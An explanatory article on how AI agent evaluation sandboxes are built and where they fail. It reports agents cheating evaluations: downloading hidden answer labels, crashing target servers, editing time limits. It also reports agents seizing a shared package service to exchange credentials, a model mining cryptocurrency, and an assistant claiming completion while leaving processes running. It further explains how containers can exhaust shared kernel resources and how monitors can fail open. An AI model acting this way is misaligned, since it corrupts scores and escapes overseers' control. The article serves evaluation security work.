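# Resource exhaustion and tampering by AI agents in evaluation sandboxes

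## What is an agent evaluation made of, and what must its sandbox guarantee?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by running code and using other tools. Evaluators measure what an agent can do by giving it tasks with checkable results, such as repairing a program or finding a hidden string of characters on a simulated network, and scoring what it produces. Companies use the scores to decide which model to deploy, researchers to track progress, and governments to judge how people could misuse a new model.

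Evaluators run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its prompts and tools and passes its actions on. The evaluation harness sets up each task, runs the agent, records what it does and produces the score. The harness includes a scorer, which decides whether the agent solved the task and may do so by running tests, comparing an answer with a stored one or asking another model for a judgement. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score always belongs to a model and its scaffold together.

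An agent that can run code to do its task can also run code to change the tests used to score it, look up the answer, fill the machine's memory or contact computers outside the sandbox. How much of this it can do depends largely on where each part of the evaluation runs and who can write to that part.

### One run from start to finish

DeepSWE is a benchmark, a fixed set of long programming tasks. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) follows one of these tasks step by step. The agent must extend ABS, a small scripting language, with a feature that picks out items at regular intervals, so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace".

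The run begins with the task's files, which in DeepSWE follow the format of a framework named Harbor. Harbor's *Core Concepts* defines a task as an instruction, a container environment and a test script. The benchmark's creators write all three parts. The agent should see the instruction and the source code of ABS, but not the tests, which contain the value "ace".

Next, the harness starts a sandbox and copies the working files into it. Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), creates a separate sandbox for every attempt so that attempts do not interfere with one another. By default, it also blocks any shared folder that would let the agent write to the evaluator's machine. Inspect's *Sandboxing* documentation explains that an agent with that access could grant later runs more privileges than the evaluator intended.

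While the agent works, the model usually runs on its developer's servers and produces only text. When the text contains a command, the scaffold runs it in the sandbox, returns the output to the model and waits for the next command. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this arrangement as a security measure, since Inspect stays outside the sandbox and every command enters through it. A tool's code runs in Inspect's process, and only the operations it sends to the sandbox run there, so cutting off the sandbox's network access does not stop a web-search tool from reaching the internet.

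Other harnesses install the agent program inside the container, where it edits files and runs commands. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking runs that is built on one such harness, BenchFlow. A recorder at the sandbox's edge cannot capture actions inside the container, so the checking system has to reconstruct them from the tool calls that the agent program reports.

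Throughout, the harness records a transcript of the agent's messages, actions, tool outputs and, where available, chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes while it works). Even a complete transcript can be misleading. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The agent benchmark *Claw-Eval* (2026) therefore scores agents using the transcript, the logs of the services that received their requests, and a snapshot of the sandbox at the end of the run.

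Harnesses differ most in how they score the agent's work after it stops. *Claw-Eval* and *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) introduce their scoring material only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot read it while working. This keeps the answers secret, but if the tests then run in the same sandbox, files, tools and background processes that the agent left there are still present and could affect the results. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents configure software for deployment, uses a stricter procedure. Its harness collects only the files that the task names in advance, tears down the agent's environment, places the files over clean copies in a fresh sandbox and runs hidden checks there.

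Houlamy and colleagues compared the arrangements in several well-known frameworks, among them one from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models:

| Framework | Where the tests run | What the agent can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Typically in the agent's sandbox, with the scorer outside | Whatever it left in the sandbox |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Lancer | In the agent's own container or machine | Whatever it left there |
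| METR Task Standard | In the agent's container, under a separate user account | Whatever the account permissions leave open |
| SWE-bench | In a fresh container, with the agent's changes applied | The changed files and, through them, the reported results |
| DeepSWE | In a separate container, with the agent's changes applied | The changed files |

In every row, the evaluator trusts the scorer's code but takes the measurements in an environment that the agent has shaped. Houlamy and colleagues built an alternative that keeps the expected answers out of the sandbox. In the ABS task, the sandbox receives the expression and returns "ace", and the comparison with the stored answer happens outside it.

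Last, the harness collects the score and stores it. Zheng and colleagues model a run as a chain of stages: setup, the agent's work, the handover of that work, the computing of the outcome, the collection of the score, and the release of logs and feedback. Earlier safeguards are wasted if the harness collects the score from a place the agent can write to, or if the released logs give the answers to the next agent. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, offers an access checklist that covers much of this. It recommends running the scoring code outside the agent's environment, keeping reference answers out of the agent's files, making the tests read-only, and copying the agent's work out before inspecting it.

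### Containers and virtual machines

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that hands out memory, processor time and access to files and the network. A container is a group of ordinary programs that the host machine's kernel keeps apart from the rest. The kernel lets them see only their own files and processes, and can cap how much memory and processor time they use. Containers start quickly and use few resources because no second operating system has to start, so one machine can run dozens. Many agent benchmarks make their containers with Docker, a common tool. The drawback is that containers share the host's kernel, so a fault in it or a careless setting can let a program escape from the container to the host. Houlamy and colleagues note that current models can already exploit a misconfigured container. AISI also advises evaluators not to rely on a restricted user account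 inside the container, since a capable model may gain full administrator rights there.

A virtual machine runs its own operating system, with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor provides that system with what looks like a complete computer, including a processor, memory, disk and network card. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel controls only the virtual machine; to reach the host, it would also have to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor. This isolation is stronger than a container's but uses more resources, since each virtual machine runs a separate operating system, though lightweight versions exist. AISI recommends virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Evaluators can also run containers inside virtual machines. For SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers, AISI put each container inside a hardened virtual machine,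 so an agent that escaped the container would still be inside the virtual machine.

### Containment, integrity and stability

A sandbox should give the evaluator three guarantees. Containment means the agent's actions do not reach systems outside the evaluation. Integrity means the score reflects the intended task. Stability means the run, and other runs on the same hardware, keep working. Any of these can fail while the others hold, so they should be considered separately rather than as one property called "security".

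Containment failed at AISI in July 2026 although the sandbox walls stood. As AISI's *Incident Report* describes, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in virtual machines with the open internet deliberately available. In 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations; in the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems, and AISI mentions no altered scorer and no failed machine. The virtual machines did their job. The trouble left through permitted egress, meaning network traffic that leaves the sandbox. (The case is not perfectly clean, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online, so those runs were not fully independent tests.)

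Zheng and colleagues describe an integrity failure in a telecom task where the agent must work out which records belong to the same customer. One agent found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answer labels and converted them into the requested format. Although the scorer ran in its own isolated environment, the submission passed all ten tests and received full marks. Nothing crashed, and the agent did no damage outside the sandbox. In another run, an agent worked honestly from the visible records and got the same score.

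Stability can fail without any misconduct. AISI warns that running too many containers at once can lead to instability and failed evaluations. The evaluator loses the runs, although no answer leaks and nothing reaches the outside world. This is resource exhaustion, which means using so much memory, disk, processing, process slots, network capacity or time that other software slows, fails or stops. A scorer can also cause it. Houlamy and colleagues found that one of their own scorers reserved memory according to a number in the agent's output, so a very large number could have exhausted the host's memory without any breach of the sandbox.

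The guarantees are separate, but a failure of one can cause another to fail. A crash leaves the evaluator without a result, or with a false one if the harness records the crash as a pass. Zheng and colleagues therefore require that crashes, timeouts and malformed outputs never count as success.

### What counts as cheating

The most direct attack on integrity is harness manipulation, in which the agent changes the tests, scorer, task files, clock or records, or makes them give false results, instead of solving the task. The agent that downloaded the customer labels did none of this, but it still cheated as evaluators generally use the word, because it reached a passing score by a route the evaluator did not intend. Three evaluators have published more exact definitions of cheating.

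The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judges cheating by the evaluator's intent. Its *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it, so that the measurement loses its validity. The two types are solution contamination, where the model obtains information that gives the solution away, and grader gaming, where the model satisfies the scorer without fulfilling the spirit of the task. In one of CAISI's cybersecurity benchmarks, models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability, and the scorer accepted it. CAISI's definition counts this as cheating whether or not the instructions prohibited it.

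AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly disallow. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task disallows. METR's definition falls somewhere between the other two, because exploiting a bug counts as cheating even if no rule mentions it.

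The choice of definition matters when an attempt to cheat fails, but in most cases it makes no difference. AISI once gave a model a task that a configuration error had made impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service in a failed attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. AISI counts this as a stark case of cheating. CAISI's definition covers solving the task in a way that spoils the measurement, and this model didn't solve the task. Cheating rates from the two organizations are therefore not comparable, because CAISI reports successful solutions and AISI reports attempts.

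None of the three requires that the model meant to deceive anyone. In the longer version of CAISI's article, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, explains that what matters is "the violation of the evaluator's intent", whatever the model understood, because an unintended solution makes the score a poor guide to performance elsewhere and penalises models that kept to the intended path. AISI states that the label does not necessarily imply deceptive intent.

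A definition that required proof of intent would also leave many cases undecided, because evaluators have no dependable way to establish what a model intended. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten when asked whether a plan it had just produced adhered to the user's intention. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted. AISI found that models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought. When they acknowledged it afterwards, they often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood.

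When the same behaviour occurs in training, it is called reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers strengthen whatever behaviour earned a high reward. The model hacks the reward when it earns it without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Evaluations give no reward, but METR uses "reward hacking" for cheating in both training and evaluations. It adds that, strictly, cheating on its evaluations is evidence that the model learned to cheat in training and that the behaviour carried over.

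Some cases are borderline under any definition. METR saw agents write code to read answer files that did not exist, and decided to count these attempts. The evaluator's intent can also be questionable. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written after finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

How an evaluator scores cheating attempts can greatly change the result. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures (its standard method), 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust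 measurement.

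## How can running out of memory, disk, processes or time break a sandbox?

Sandboxes on one machine share its memory, processors and disk, so an agent can ruin another agent's run without accessing its files. A program with a memory leak, or a build that starts too many compilers at once, can use up any resource the evaluator has not capped. Some resources are easy to cap for each container, but others have no per-container cap. Even where a cap exists, some kinds of work are not counted toward it.

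### How Linux counts what a container uses

Linux limits containers through control groups, or cgroups. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's manual for them, describes a tree of groups. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and any process it starts joins the same group. The kernel applies a group's limits to the combined use of all its processes, so an agent can't get around a cap by splitting its work among many processes. A group inside another can tighten the limits it inherits but can't loosen them.

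An evaluator can give each container a share of a resource or a cap on it. Shares matter only when containers compete for the resource. If two busy containers have shares of 100 and 200, they get a third and two-thirds of the processor time, but either can use all of it while the other is idle. A cap applies even when the rest of the machine is idle. Containers have no cap by default, and the kernel lets the caps an evaluator sets add up to more than the host has, which is called overcommitment.

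### What happens at each limit

Cgroups offer two memory limits. When a group exceeds the lower one, the kernel slows the group's processes and tries to reclaim memory from them, for example by dropping cached file contents, without killing any. Heo recommends this limit when an outside program watches the container and can either grant more memory or end the run. At the higher, hard limit, if the kernel can't reclaim enough memory, its out-of-memory killer ends a process inside the group, while other containers keep running.

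When a sandbox reaches its memory limit, the kernel by default kills one process and leaves the others running, which can make the failure confusing. If the killed process is a database the task depends on, the agent keeps working in a broken environment. Evaluators can configure the kernel to kill every process in the control group instead, which ends the run clearly. The kernel also counts these kills for each control group, so a harness can check whether a failed run had hit its memory limit.

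It is worse when the host itself runs out of memory, because the kernel can then kill a process anywhere on the machine, including one in a container that is well below its own memory limit.

Limits on processor time slow programs down without crashing them. The kernel gives the group a quota for each period, by default a tenth of a second, and pauses the group when it uses up its quota until the next period begins. If the evaluator sets neither caps nor shares that favour the host's own software, a sandbox running heavy computations slows the harness and monitors on the same machine.

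Process IDs are easier to overlook. Every running process or thread needs one, and the supply is finite. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers across many machines, and its *Process ID Limits And Reservations* warns that it is trivial to use up the IDs without reaching any other limit. A program that keeps launching copies of itself can do this while using little memory. When a container reaches its cap, the kernel refuses to start new processes in it, but existing ones keep running. Without a cap, the whole machine can run out of IDs, leaving none for the software that manages the containers.

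In an example from Kubernetes, a machine has 262,144 process IDs and fewer than 250 pods. Capping each pod at 1,000 IDs limits the pods to about 250,000 in total, which leaves about 12,000 for the host. But some Linux installations allow only 32,768 IDs, so 33 pods with the same cap could use them all.

The cgroup limits for disks control how fast a container reads and writes, and the kernel delays operations that exceed them. They don't limit how much the container stores, so it can fill a disk it shares with other programs. A disk can also run out of inodes, the records it keeps for each file, while most of its space is free, because a small file needs an inode just as a large one does. In both cases, no program can save new files on that disk. This affects other sandboxes, and also the harness if it saves its transcripts there. Evaluators can prevent this with a storage quota for each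 container or a separate disk for the harness.

Logs can also fill disks. Container systems usually save a program's output to a log file on the host, so an agent that prints endlessly uses disk space outside its own files. Capping the log size limits this, but the evaluator then loses part of the record.

Kubernetes can free up resources when a whole machine runs short. According to Kubernetes' *Node-pressure Eviction*, a program called the kubelet on each machine monitors free memory, disk space and file entries. By default it acts when less than 100 MiB of memory, 10% of the main disk's space or 5% of its file entries remain. If the disk is short, it first deletes dead containers and unused container images. If that doesn't free enough, it evicts pods, stopping them immediately with no time to save anything. Logs count towards a pod's disk use, so the endlessly printing agent's pod is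 a likely candidate for eviction.

The backstop has gaps. The kubelet checks only every ten seconds, so the kernel's out-of-memory killer may act first if memory use rises quickly. Process IDs have no default threshold. Even if an operator sets one, the kubelet only reacts to a shortage and does not stop a pod from taking more IDs. If an operator changes one default threshold, the others drop to zero unless a separate setting preserves them, so someone who raises the memory threshold to protect a monitor could switch off disk protection.

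Linux counts network connections, timers and the pipes between programs as open files, and limits the total number of open files across the whole machine. When the machine reaches that limit, containers can't start programs, because starting a program requires opening its file. Linux can also limit open files for each process or user, but no cgroup limits them for a container. Processes with full administrator rights are exempt from the machine-wide limit, so a privileged monitor may keep working during a shortage that stops an ordinary one.

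Network connections can run out in a similar way. A host that filters traffic usually keeps a table of current connections, which all its containers share. When the table is full, the host starts dropping packets at random. Downloads fail and tools lose contact with their servers, even in containers that didn't cause the problem. Firewall rules that limit each container's connections help prevent this.

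Cgroups can't limit wall-clock time (real elapsed time), so the harness must time the run from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change the clock, and stop the run when time is up. It must stop every process in the run, because processes started by the main program may keep running after that program is stopped. The kernel can kill all the processes in a cgroup in one operation, including any that are just starting.

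Limits on other resources can also make a run exceed its time limit. A job that needs one minute of processor time takes at least two minutes in a container capped at half a core. If another workload on the same machine is also using most of the disk's capacity, the run may miss its deadline through no fault of the agent.

### Work that escapes the count

Cgroups count the work that a container's own processes do, but a container also causes work elsewhere on the host. The kernel filters the container's network packets and writes its data to disk, and system services log its activity. The kernel often does this work in its own processes, which belong to no container, or in brief interruptions that it doesn't count toward any container.

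In *Houdini's Escape*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2019) measured how much work a container with few privileges could cause in this way. They ran Docker containers with limits on processor use on a 12-core laboratory machine and a 36-core server rented from Amazon, and tested five classes of uncounted work.

The largest effect came from how the host handled program errors. After each error, the kernel started a reporting program on the host. Because the kernel had started it, the program's work did not count against the container. A container using 22.5% of one core could keep all 36 cores of the Amazon server busy. At the peak, the host did about 200 times as much work as was counted against the container. Limiting the container to 50 processes reduced this only to 144 times on the Amazon server. Other containers lost 85% to 95% of their processor and memory performance, and moving them to different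 cores made little difference.

Linux collects new data in memory and writes it to disk later. The researchers also found that a container could slow a neighbour by repeatedly triggering these delayed writes, even though it produced no data itself. The neighbour's speed for writing large files fell to 2% of normal on the laboratory machine and 13% on the Amazon server. The system's statistics showed no disk activity for the container responsible.

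The other classes had smaller effects, but they involve software that many evaluations rely on. A container capped at one core made Docker's management software and the kernel use about two more cores. On the laboratory machine, with 10,000 packet-filtering rules in place, ordinary network traffic caused around 40% extra processor use, most of it on a single core. Uncounted logging wrote about 2 MB per second. On the slower disk, this created a backlog that the host was still writing long after the container went idle. An evaluator who starts a new run on that machine would measure it under conditions left by the old one.

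A second problem is that containers share many of the kernel's internal tables and counters. *Demons in the Shared Kernel* (Yang, Shen et al., 2021) found 1,010 such resources through an automated analysis of the kernel's code, 501 of which a container could use up repeatedly. At the time, Linux had 13 cgroup controllers. Twelve covered physical resources such as memory and processor time, and only the one for process IDs covered the kernel's own bookkeeping.

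They then tried to exhaust seven of them from a container that had no special privileges and used no kernel bug. They repeated the tests on four commercial clouds (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba):

| Shared resource | What failed for other containers | Clouds affected |
|---|---|---|
| Open files | Opening files and starting programs | 4 of 4 |
| Terminals | New remote logins | 4 of 4 |
| Tracked network connections | Delivery of packets, at random | 4 of 4 |
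| Process IDs | Starting processes | 3 of 4 |
| Room for data waiting to go to disk | Over 90% of disk performance | 3 of 4 |
| Stock of random numbers | Programs that needed them had to wait | 2 of 4 |
| File entries | Creating files | 1 of 4 |

In the delayed-write tests, disk performance fell to between 1.2% and 6.7% of normal on the three affected clouds. On the researchers' own machine, writes to memory slowed by 97.3%. Losing remote logins would be awkward for an evaluator, who might need to log in to find out what had gone wrong.

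Yang and colleagues set up the shared containers themselves, much as an evaluator does when running dozens of containers on one machine. Cloud companies normally separate their customers with virtual machines, so these results don't mean that one cloud customer could do this to another.

Kernel developers have since fixed some of these problems. Linux 5.10 removed the wait for random numbers. The newer version of cgroups, which Heo documents, can count delayed disk writes against the container that produced the data, though only on five types of filesystem. This doesn't fully solve the problem Gao and colleagues found, because a container can trigger the writing without having produced any of the data. The newer version also counts several kinds of kernel memory and network buffers, but according to the manual, memory tracking is still "not completely water-tight".

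Complete accounting would slow everything down, because one kernel process may serve every container on the machine, and the kernel would have to trace each small piece of work back to the container that caused it. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting how often containers can trigger the operations that use the most resources. When Yang and colleagues reported their findings to Docker, its security team replied that containers can only use the limits the kernel provides. Even gVisor, which puts an extra layer of software between containers and the host's kernel, stopped only five of the seven attacks.

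Measuring resource use would not catch every kind of interference. While the kernel changes a shared table, it locks the table and makes other processes wait. *Using Trātṛ to tame Adversarial Synchronization* describes attacks in which an unprivileged container makes the kernel hold such locks for longer, which delays other containers. In some attacks, the container makes a shared table grow, and the slowdown persists after the container becomes inactive. The researchers built a kernel extension that detects and limits these attacks with little overhead.

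### When exhaustion weakens containment

Almost all the failures described so far are losses of stability. The containers in these experiments slowed or stopped their neighbours, but they didn't read their neighbours' files or take control of the host.

In one small exception, Gao and colleagues used deliberate disk slowdowns to send data between two containers that had no other connection, at 2 bits per second with an error rate of 2%. That is about 900 bytes an hour, enough for a short answer. Both containers have to cooperate, so this method would matter only if agents in separate sandboxes were already working together.

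A more practical danger is that exhaustion stops the software that guards the sandbox's boundary or monitors activity inside it. The harm then depends on how the system behaves without that software. A system that blocks the activity fails closed, and one that lets it continue unchecked fails open. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists failing open as a weakness in its own right.

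MITRE's *CWE-636*, which covers failing open, gives an example caused by exhaustion. A network switch keeps a table of which computer is on which port, so that it can send each message only to its recipient. If the table overflows, some switches send every message to every port, and an eavesdropper can read them all. When Yang and colleagues tested a full connection table, the host dropped packets instead, which disrupts the evaluation but doesn't let traffic past the filter.

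Throughout an evaluation, running out of a resource can make the system fail open or closed. Suppose a monitor has to approve certain actions before the agent can take them, and it runs out of memory and crashes. The system fails closed if the harness waits for a response and fails open if the harness treats the lack of a response as approval. If the disk is full and the harness can't save the transcript but lets the agent continue, that part of the run goes unrecorded. A harness can avoid this by freezing the sandbox, since Linux can pause every process in a group and resume them later.

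Failing closed lets a full disk stop every run, so an agent that can fill the disk can halt the evaluation. MITRE attributes fail-open designs mostly to the desire to keep a product working and reduce administration and support costs, and an evaluator with hundreds of runs to finish has a similar incentive. For most evaluations, though, a lost run is easier to fix than an unmonitored one, because the evaluator knows the run is missing and can repeat it.

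Kubernetes can stop a monitor when a sandbox uses up a machine's process IDs or file entries. The kubelet chooses which pods to stop by priority, so it could stop a monitor with a lower priority than the sandboxes first, while the sandbox that caused the shortage keeps running. Monitoring software often runs as one pod on each machine, and the Kubernetes documentation recommends giving such pods high priority if operators don't want the kubelet to evict them. A machine with no free process IDs may also be unable to run the kubelet itself.

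Few public records show resource exhaustion weakening isolation. MITRE noted in 2008 that there were few public examples of designs that fail open, because such flaws are hard to fix and people rarely report them. It cites a 2005 vulnerability in software that mishandled large numbers of resources, but neither that case nor the network switch involves a container. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a newer public database, lists 129 vulnerabilities of this type, but they are not limited to resource exhaustion. For example, one from June 2026 involves a chat connection that failed open when a message lacked a piece of information.

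There is good published evidence that resource exhaustion can disable neighbouring containers, but very little that it has let code escape a sandbox. The shortage of records is only mildly reassuring, because vulnerability databases mainly cover widely used software. They would probably never include an evaluator's private rule for what to do when a monitor stops responding.

### How many sandboxes fit on one machine?

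Suppose a host has 64 GB of memory and runs 20 sandboxes, each capped at 4 GB. Together, the sandboxes could try to use up to 80 GB without any of them exceeding its cap. Sixteen full sandboxes would take all 64 GB and leave nothing for the other four, the kernel or the monitors. If the evaluator reserves 8 GB for the host and monitors, the remaining 56 GB is enough for 14 full sandboxes.

Running 20 anyway assumes that they won't all need their memory at once. If each sandbox used all of its memory half the time and none the other half, independently of the rest, 15 or more would be full at once only about 2% of the time. But evaluators often run the same task many times in parallel, and those runs may all reach the step that needs the most memory at about the same moment, so the risk can be much higher than 2%.

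On Kubernetes, the evaluator can enforce the safer choice automatically by setting each pod's memory request, the amount the system reserves for it, equal to its cap. If both are 4 GB, Kubernetes places only 14 of these sandboxes on the machine. If their processor requests also equal their caps, the kubelet will never evict one because another pod used too much. With a request of 2 GB and a cap of 4 GB, 28 sandboxes fit, but any that uses more than 2 GB is among the first to be evicted when memory runs short.

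Kubernetes doesn't reserve resources for the host by default, so pods can use everything the machine has. Kubernetes' *Reserve Compute Resources for System Daemons* gives an example of a machine with 32 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a GB). It reserves 2 GiB for Kubernetes' own software, 1 GiB for the operating system and 0.5 GiB as a margin that triggers evictions, which leaves 28.5 GiB for pods. The reserved share is about 11%, close to the 12.5% in the 64 GB example. Monitors that run as pods use the memory left for pods, so an evaluator needs to allow for them separately.

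Reserving memory for the host limits how much the sandboxes can use, but it doesn't stop the host's own services from using more than was reserved. Operators can cap those services too, but the Kubernetes documentation warns that a cap based on a poor estimate can get critical services killed, and advises taking detailed measurements first.

The same arithmetic works for process IDs and disk space, but not for open files, because containers have no individual caps on open files to add up. For resources without such caps, Yang and colleagues recommend monitoring what containers use. For security-critical work, they prefer virtual machines, which don't share these tables.

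## Have agents exhausted their resources or changed their limits, and do limits alter scores?

Programs exhausted memory and got around limits long before language models could run code. In 1997, students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against one another on an unlimited board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an entry that won many games by making its opponents run out of memory.

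The entry was a neural network produced by artificial evolution, a process that makes random variants of a program, keeps the most successful and makes new variants from those. The network could choose a square at any distance, and variants that opened with an extremely distant move often won. The opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Forfeits counted as wins, so the process favored these variants. The network's only input was the board, which gave it no information about why it was winning.

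Lehman and colleagues also describe a case involving GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and rewards each variant for the number of tests it passes. In one project, researchers capped each variant's processor time to stop runaway programs. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so these programs never reached the cap. A harness that limits processor time but not wall-clock time has the same gap.

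The best-known early case with a language model is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI and academic partners released in 2024. It uses language models to propose a machine-learning experiment, write and run the code, and write a paper on the results. Lu, Lu and colleagues report that in one run it wrote code that relaunched the program, and the number of processes grew until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a copy of the model it was training after every update, filling nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

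Nobody was training the AI Scientist during these runs, so it earned no reward in the usual sense. It had instructions to complete its experiments, and after an error or timeout it received the error message and another chance to fix the code. A longer time limit would have prevented the timeouts. The researchers ran the system with very little sandboxing and later recommended containers and storage limits.

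The relaunching and the stored copies look like accidents. Faulty or wasteful code used up resources, and nothing suggests this helped the system with its task. The attempt to extend the time limit was deliberate, at least in the sense that the edit had no other purpose. *AgentTime* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can control how long they work, avoids this problem by timing runs from outside the container.

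### The outage at OpenAI

An agent can also exhaust a resource as a side effect of pursuing another goal. The best-documented example is an outage at OpenAI on 4 July 2026, which OpenAI describes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents worked in containers that were supposed to have no internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted and many containers shared. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory and gained administrator control of it. Over the next eight days, they ran their own commands on the service and used it as a message board to exchange results and credentials.

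OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The heavy traffic continued, and late on 4 July Artifactory became unavailable. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and altered settings, and realised that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents soon found another flaw, which led to the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

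OpenAI attributes the outage to sustained, high-volume activity and doesn't suggest that any agent was trying to take the service down. The agents also had a reason to keep Artifactory running, since they were using it to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the wider incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later, so OpenAI's account of the outage has not been independently checked.

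That account gives no traffic figures and doesn't name the resource that ran out, but it shows that uncounted work can cause problems beyond a single host. Container caps don't limit the work an agent's requests cause on a shared service, and when that service fails, every container that depends on it is affected. An evaluator would need to limit requests at the service.

Responders found the compromise while dealing with a breakdown, eight days after an alert that pointed to the same run. An evaluator who treats an overloaded service as a routine fault, restarts it and continues could miss a containment failure.

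### Mining, endless loops and altered times

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, a coding model from teams affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, mined cryptocurrency without authorization during its training. The model used some of the graphics processors assigned to its training, which slowed the training and raised its cost. The team began investigating when a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. They first suspected a bad network setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running code.

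No prompt asked for mining, and the tasks didn't require it. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour one of several "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The label is odd because an instrumental action serves a further goal, and the researchers don't identify one for the mining. But mining takes several purposeful steps, so it's also hard to call it an accident. The researchers don't publish any of the model's reasoning from these episodes or say how many there were. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) is a news report on the same paper, so it doesn't count as a second source. Its headline also implies more intent than the paper establishes.

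Agents can also waste resources through carelessness. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke misbehavior in AI assistants that had email, a chat server and file storage. In one test, a researcher asked an assistant to keep writing the time of its last check into a file and to monitor whether that file was out of date. The assistant started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop. It still left both programs running and offered to build a version for more files.

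In another test, two assistants told to reply to each other's messages kept doing so for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In a third test, about ten emails with 10 MB attachments disabled a mail server.

These failures are weak evidence about what agents do unprompted, because the testers set out to cause them. They do show that an agent may leave programs running after reporting that it has finished. In an evaluation, those programs could still be using memory when the tests start.

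Public reports of agents changing time settings are rarer. OpenAI found one case in training, where a task required an agent to publish a post with a particular update time. The agent's interface had no way to set the time, so the agent gained administrator rights on its machine and changed the time there. It received a reward for doing so. The agent acted deliberately, but the task required it to change that time, and the time did not affect how long the agent could run.

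There is very little evidence that agents deliberately exhaust resources to get a better score. The AI Scientist tried to change a limit, which is different from using up a resource. The models that CAISI caught crashing a target server are a closer match, because the crash earned them a pass, but a program can crash without running out of any resource. No well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 clearly shows a language-model agent filling memory, disk or the process table to raise its score.

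Such cases could go unnoticed because evaluators often record a crash as an infrastructure error and repeat the run, which leaves little reason to read the transcript. But the tic-tac-toe program succeeded because a crash counted in its favour. In most agent evaluations a crash counts as a failure or leads to a rerun, so an agent has little to gain from one unless a flaw in the harness turns it into a pass.

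### How memory limits change scores

Resource limits affect far more results through ordinary use than through misbehaviour. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains the mismatch. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system reserved exactly that amount and killed any container that exceeded its memory allowance, even for a moment. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

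Anthropic measured the effect by running the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

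Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the score barely changed because most of the agents that had been crashing weren't on the way to a correct solution.

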